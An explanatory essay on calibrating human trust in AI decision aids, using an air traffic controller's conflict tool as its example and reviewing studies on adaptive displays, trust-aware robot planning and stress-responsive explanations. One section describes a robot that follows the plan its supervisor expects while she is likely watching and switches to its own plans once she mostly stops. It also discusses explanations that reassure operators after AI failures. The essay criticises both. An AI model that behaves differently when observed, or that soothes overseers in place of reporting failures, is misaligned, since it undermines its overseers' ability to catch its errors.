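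Designers can also use the difference between hard and soft dependencies to decide what to prepare for. If the controller can find every conflict without the tool, its warnings are a second check, and losing them makes her work less safe but still possible. If the centre has given her more aircraft than she could handle alone, she needs the tool, and the centre needs a plan for reducing traffic when it fails.

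Johnson and colleagues applied their method in the DARPA Virtual Robotics Challenge, in which 26 teams from eight countries competed at three tasks with simulated disaster-response robots. A competition is a demanding test of a whole system, but it can't show how much designing for interdependence helped, because the teams also differed in their software, skills and preparation.

In *Transparent and Explainable Agents for Human-Agent Teaming*, Verhagen (2026) studied interdependence more directly, in simulated environments. He found first evidence that people calibrate their trust more accurately when they act jointly with a machine. He also found that the effects of transparency and explanation depended on how the person and machine relied on each other. A display that helps someone supervise a robot may therefore not help someone who works alongside it.

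Verhagen's robot for firefighters is one example of a middle course. Firefighters usually steer such robots by camera, which is difficult in poor visibility. His robot instead proposes a place to go next, explains the proposal and drives there itself. The firefighter can judge each destination without having to follow every movement.

### One record, several explanations

The interviewed controllers wanted little explanation for themselves during live traffic and much more for reports. A tool could keep one full record of every advisory and show each person the parts she needs. The controller would see the turn and the predicted gap. Her colleague in the next sector would see that an aircraft will arrive at an unusual altitude, and why. An engineer could open the list of solutions that the tool rejected. Because these accounts would come from one record made at the time, they would be less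 likely to contradict each other.

If each person sees only her own part of the record, nobody may connect facts that reveal a problem only when combined. Suppose the controller knows that a storm has just moved, and an engineer knows that the tool's weather data arrive twenty minutes late. Either fact looks harmless alone, but together they mean that the tool is sending aircraft into the storm. Anyone on the team should therefore be able to open the full record, and the people who run the tool should tell controllers about faults that could affect its advice.

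### A display that adapts to trust

The information a controller needs on the screen depends on her workload and how much she trusts the tool. A system could estimate both and adjust. Akash, McMahon and colleagues (2020), in *Human Trust-based Feedback Control*, built a program that changes how much information a robot shows. Zahedi and Sreedharan (2021), in *Trust-Aware Planning*, changed the robot's behaviour instead. Both systems use a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which a system's actions affect which state comes next and each step brings a reward or penalty.

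| | Adaptive display | Trust-aware robot |
|---|---|---|
| States | Trust (low or high) and workload (low or high) | Four levels of trust |
| Actions | Show little, some or much information | Follow the expected plan, the cheapest plan or a compromise |
| Evidence about the person | Whether she follows advice, and how fast she responds | Her answers to a trust questionnaire |
| Costs to minimise | Time lost to bad decisions and to thinking | The cost of the plan, and of her stopping it |

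In the display experiment, participants searched buildings that might contain gunmen. A robot surveyed each building first and recommended light or heavy armour. Searching took three seconds in light armour and seven in heavy, but participants in light armour lost another 20 seconds if they met gunmen. The robot was right 70 percent of the time. The least detailed display gave the robot's finding and recommendation. The middle one added a bar showing the level of danger the robot had sensed, and the most detailed added seven thermal images from inside the building.

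Half of the buildings contained gunmen. By these figures, always following the robot would take an average of eight seconds per building, and always wearing heavy armour would take seven. Someone who could always tell from the images whether gunmen were present would take five. The images could therefore save a trusting participant up to three seconds per building, provided that she could study them in less time than that.

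The program can't observe trust, so it estimates the probability that the person trusts the robot and updates it after each of the person's decisions. Akash and colleagues estimated the model from data on 196 people. In the model, a new participant had an 87 percent chance of trusting the robot. People in the high-trust state followed the recommendation 98 percent of the time, and those in the low-trust state rejected it more than 99 percent of the time. Ignoring other changes, a single rejection would lower the estimated chance of high trust from 87 to 13 percent.

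With figures this extreme, the model's "trust" is almost the same as reliance. A participant who trusted the robot but saw a gunman in one of the images would count as distrustful as soon as she overruled it.

The program then chooses the display with the best expected total reward:

total reward = ζ × reward for the decision + (1 − ζ) × reward for a fast response

Both rewards are negative and are measured in seconds lost. With ζ at 0.5, the program mostly chose the middle setting and never showed the images. With ζ at 0.91 or 0.95, it showed them when it estimated that trust was very high, so that participants would notice when the robot was wrong. In most situations, showing the images was also the setting most likely to turn high trust into low trust.

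Akash and colleagues tested three versions of the program on another 197 people. Participants made the best decisions when they always saw the images, but they were also slowest. The adaptive displays fell between the highest and lowest fixed settings on both measures. With ζ at 0.91, participants made better but slower decisions than with the fixed middle setting. Designers can use ζ to balance accuracy and speed, but the experiment gives little evidence that adapting the display works better than choosing one good fixed setting. The model might do better with different training data, because it was trained on data from people whose display stayed the same throughout a mission and was then used with people whose display kept changing.

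### A robot that becomes less predictable as trust grows

Zahedi and Sreedharan consider a supervisor who can either watch a robot or do other work. Her understanding of the task differs from the robot's, so she might expect it to take a corridor that its map shows is full of rubble. The robot can follow the less efficient plan she expects, or follow its most efficient plan and risk her stopping it. It can also explain enough of its map to make the efficient plan look sensible, and their model counts explaining as part of the effort the plan takes.

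If the robot follows a plan she fully expects, her trust rises by one level. For any other plan, the chances are:

trust rises = 1 − ω

trust stays the same = ω × q

trust falls = ω × (1 − q)

Here ω is the chance that she watches, which shrinks as her trust grows, and q is between 0 and 1 and depends on how close the plan is to the one she expects. Her trust can rise when she doesn't watch, because she learns only that the robot reached its goal. At the highest level it can't rise further, so it stays the same. The expected cost of a plan is:

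expected cost = (1 − ω) × cost of the plan + ω × cost if she watches

The cost if she watches includes the work the robot does before she stops it and a penalty for not reaching the goal.

Zahedi and Sreedharan tried the method on a simulated Mars rover whose human supervisor believed it had to do extra work before taking a picture. She always watched the rover at the lowest level of trust, and watched it 74, 49 and 24 percent of the time at the three higher levels. The best policy was for the rover to do what she expected at every level except the highest, where it switched to the lowest-cost plan. Starting from the lowest level, this policy had an expected long-run cost of 179, compared with 416 for always doing what she expected.

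By these figures, once her trust had reached the top level, the rover would use the more efficient plan on about 81 percent of its tasks. She would see it do so on about 19 percent of all tasks. Each time she saw this, her trust would drop by one level, and one task done her way would restore it.

In the user study, 79 people supervised a robot on a grid map for ten rounds. They could watch it or label images for extra points, but they lost points if it failed while they were labelling. The robot followed the expected plan when trust was at the two lower levels and its most efficient plan at the two higher ones. By the last round, average trust was 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.55 for a robot that chose between the two plans at random and 0.39 for one that always chose the most efficient plan. Trust grew even faster when a robot always followed the expected plan, but that robot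 used far more resources in total, counting both its plans and people's time.

The size of that saving depends on how the researchers weighted the robot's actions. They weighted some, such as clearing rubble, up to 245 times as heavily as an ordinary move. They also excluded participants who had watched three rounds or fewer, because those people had seen too little of the robot to judge it. That's reasonable for comparing trust, but it leaves out the people who stopped watching soonest, and the design depends on people watching less.

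### Explanations that respond to stress

Neither system would suit an emergency team whose members have no time to fill in questionnaires or build a history with the AI. In *Adaptive XAI in High Stakes Environments*, Fernando, Nakisa and colleagues (2025) propose inferring trust from sensors that record brain activity, heartbeat and eye movements. Software would turn these signals into estimates of workload, stress and emotion. A set of rules would then combine the estimates with the AI's recent performance to classify trust as low, medium or high.

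The rules are "fuzzy", so a reading can belong partly to two categories. For example, a stress level of 0.6 counts as two-thirds medium and one-third high. One rule gives low trust when workload and stress are high and emotion is negative. Another gives high trust when stress is low, emotion is positive and the AI's performance score is above 0.8. The system would then adjust the timing, length, detail and form of its explanations. A stressed rescuer working with a search drone might hear "Clear path detected. High certainty." Once she was calmer, she could explore a detailed map.

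This framework is conceptual, and Fernando and colleagues leave testing it to future work. Its rule that trust is low whenever workload is high looks doubtful for air traffic control, because several ARTIMATION experts expected to accept advice more readily when they were busy. A system that wrongly classified a busy controller as distrustful might try to raise her trust just when she was most likely to follow bad advice. The system's designers call it non-intrusive, but she might disagree if she had to wear electrodes at work.

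### Managing trust without misleading

The trust-aware robot does what its supervisor expects while she is likely to be watching, and something else once she has mostly stopped. Few managers would accept that from an employee. Her record of the robot's behavior also consists largely of plans it chose to win her trust, so she can learn little from it about the lower-effort plans she now relies on the robot to carry out unwatched.

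Zahedi and Sreedharan assume that the robot's picture of the task is correct. If it is, the efficient plan reaches the goal, and the supervisor gets time for other work and loses nothing by not watching. They acknowledge that the assumption can fail, and propose that the robot allow for a small chance of failing when nobody is watching and attach a large penalty to such failures. Building complete trust would then no longer be worthwhile for the robot, and the supervisor would keep watching more often.

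That helps if the robot's estimate of its own reliability is sound. A robot with an outdated map would not predict failure, so its calculations would still favour winning her trust. At the highest level of trust, she would miss about three in four of its unexpected plans while they were under way, including any that the outdated map had made dangerous.

Before the first task, the designers could also tell the supervisor that the robot will take unfamiliar routes once her ratings are high, and show her recordings of it doing so. She would then be agreeing to the behaviour she will actually depend on. The robot might save less, because some supervisors would keep watching it, but those who stopped would have a better reason for stopping.

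The system's goal also matters. Akash and colleagues reward good and fast decisions but not trust itself, and their program shows more evidence when people seem too trusting. Fernando and colleagues describe higher trust as a goal. When the AI performs badly, one of their adaptation rules offers "corrective, fallback or reassuring explanations to recover trust", supported by confidence indicators. An operator whose AI keeps failing needs to be told about the failures, and reassurance could restore her trust before the AI becomes reliable. Fernando and colleagues call for safeguards against miscalibrated trust, but only as future work.

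A sensible limit would let the system use its estimates of an operator's trust or stress to decide when a message appears and how long it is, but not to withhold bad news. She should also be able to call up everything the system has left out. This only partly answers the objection. People seldom ask for information they don't know exists, so whoever chooses the default display still steers them.

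### Other ways to earn the same trust

Other information can serve some of the purposes of an explanation. Performance figures are the quickest to read, and they helped people in the income experiment when they applied to similar cases. For the conflict tool, "No failures in 20 storm advisories" is better than "100 percent reliable in storms" because it also shows the controller how limited the evidence is. A confidence score needs its own record, showing how often the tool was right when it gave a score of 90 percent.

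Designers can also divide the work differently so that fewer outputs need explaining. If the tool resolved simple conflicts itself, the controller would have fewer advisories to read, but she would also see fewer of the tool's results and get less practice at solving conflicts. Changing the division during a shift is harder. Johnson and colleagues, who had worked on such systems for years, found it difficult to decide what to change and when, and to predict how a change would affect the rest of the team.

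Training together gives the controller experience that live traffic can't supply. Human teams develop a shared understanding of their task, equipment and teammates, which lets them predict each other. In two days in a simulator with the tool, a controller and her colleagues could work through 60 storm conflicts, three times as many as she met in a year. Instructors could plant errors in the tool's advice for six of them. She would learn to recognise bad advice, and the centre would find out whether she catches it. The planted errors would have to resemble the tool's real ones, or she would learn to look for the wrong errors.

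Feedback about outcomes can help the controller learn more from ordinary work. Failures may be too rare for her to learn much from them, but every advisory also contains a prediction. If the tool predicted a gap of seven miles and the aircraft passed safely five and a half miles apart, the error is still evidence of how well the tool predicts in that kind of traffic. A weekly summary could compare predicted and actual gaps separately for calm weather and storms. It could also include simulated results for advice she rejected, which she would otherwise never see.

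After an update, the tool's old record may no longer apply to exactly the cases where the operator relies on it. The centre can run both versions on recorded traffic before anyone uses the new one. To show with 95 percent confidence that the tool fails in fewer than 1 percent of storm conflicts, the centre needs about 300 independent cases without a failure. At 20 a year, the controller would need 15 years to see that many. A computer could process 300 recordings overnight. Engineers would still have to simulate what happens after each new instruction, because the recorded aircraft were responding to different instructions.

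### The controller's team on three different days

The table illustrates how these ideas might apply to the controller's sector. Nobody has tested this combination. Throughout, she makes the decisions and instructs the pilots herself.

| | First week | Hundredth day | Day after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the team uses the tool | Quiet traffic, with an instructor beside her | All calm traffic, and storms with a second controller | As before, except for conflicts on which the two versions differ |
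| Always on the screen | The turn, the predicted gap and the main reason | The turn and the predicted gap | The same, with the new version number |
| On request | Why the tool rejected her alternative, and its record in similar traffic | The same | Also what the old version would have advised |
| A reason appears unasked | Closed airspace, few earlier cases, or a change from earlier advice | The same | Also when the two versions disagree |
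| Stored | Data received, options compared, advice, and her response | The same, with the outcomes of past advice | The same, for both versions |

Before her first week, the trainee has practiced with the tool in the simulator and seen it fail. The main reason for the tool's advice stays on the screen because she is still learning what the tool takes into account, and in quiet traffic she has time to read it. She sometimes says what she would do before seeing the advice, which gives the instructor a record of where she and the tool differ.

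By the hundredth day, she no longer needs a reason for every routine turn, so the screen shows only the turn and the predicted gap. The triggers still add a reason in unusual cases, because she may not notice that a case is unusual. Suppose ten advisories in 1,000 are wrong, and the triggers pick out 50, including eight of the wrong ones. Each of those 50 then has a 16 percent chance of being wrong, compared with about 0.2 percent for the rest. With the illustrative values used earlier for the worth of an explanation, she should read the explanations for those 50 and can skip the others.

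That leaves two bad advisories unmarked. She has to catch those herself or rely on the centre's other safeguards, such as the second controller in storms. Every few weeks she returns to the simulator, where some of the routine advice is wrong, so the centre can test whether she still checks it. If she misses more errors than she did in her first week, her declining use of the "Why?" button was a bad sign.

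The engineers run both versions on recorded traffic, then install the update on a quiet night. Suppose the new version solves most conflicts better but gives different advice on 40 of the 300 storm recordings. Her briefing includes this fact in one sentence and shows her three of the 40. The advice has hardly changed in calm traffic, so her year of experience still applies there and she keeps the hundredth-day display. When the versions disagree on a storm conflict, she and the second controller go back to solving it before looking at the advice.

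On the first stormy afternoon, the tool recommends turning one aircraft, where the old version would have moved both. The screen shows both solutions and explains that the new version treats the closed airspace as open above 35,000 feet. The second controller calls the weather desk and learns that the storm reaches 38,000 feet, so the two controllers move both aircraft.
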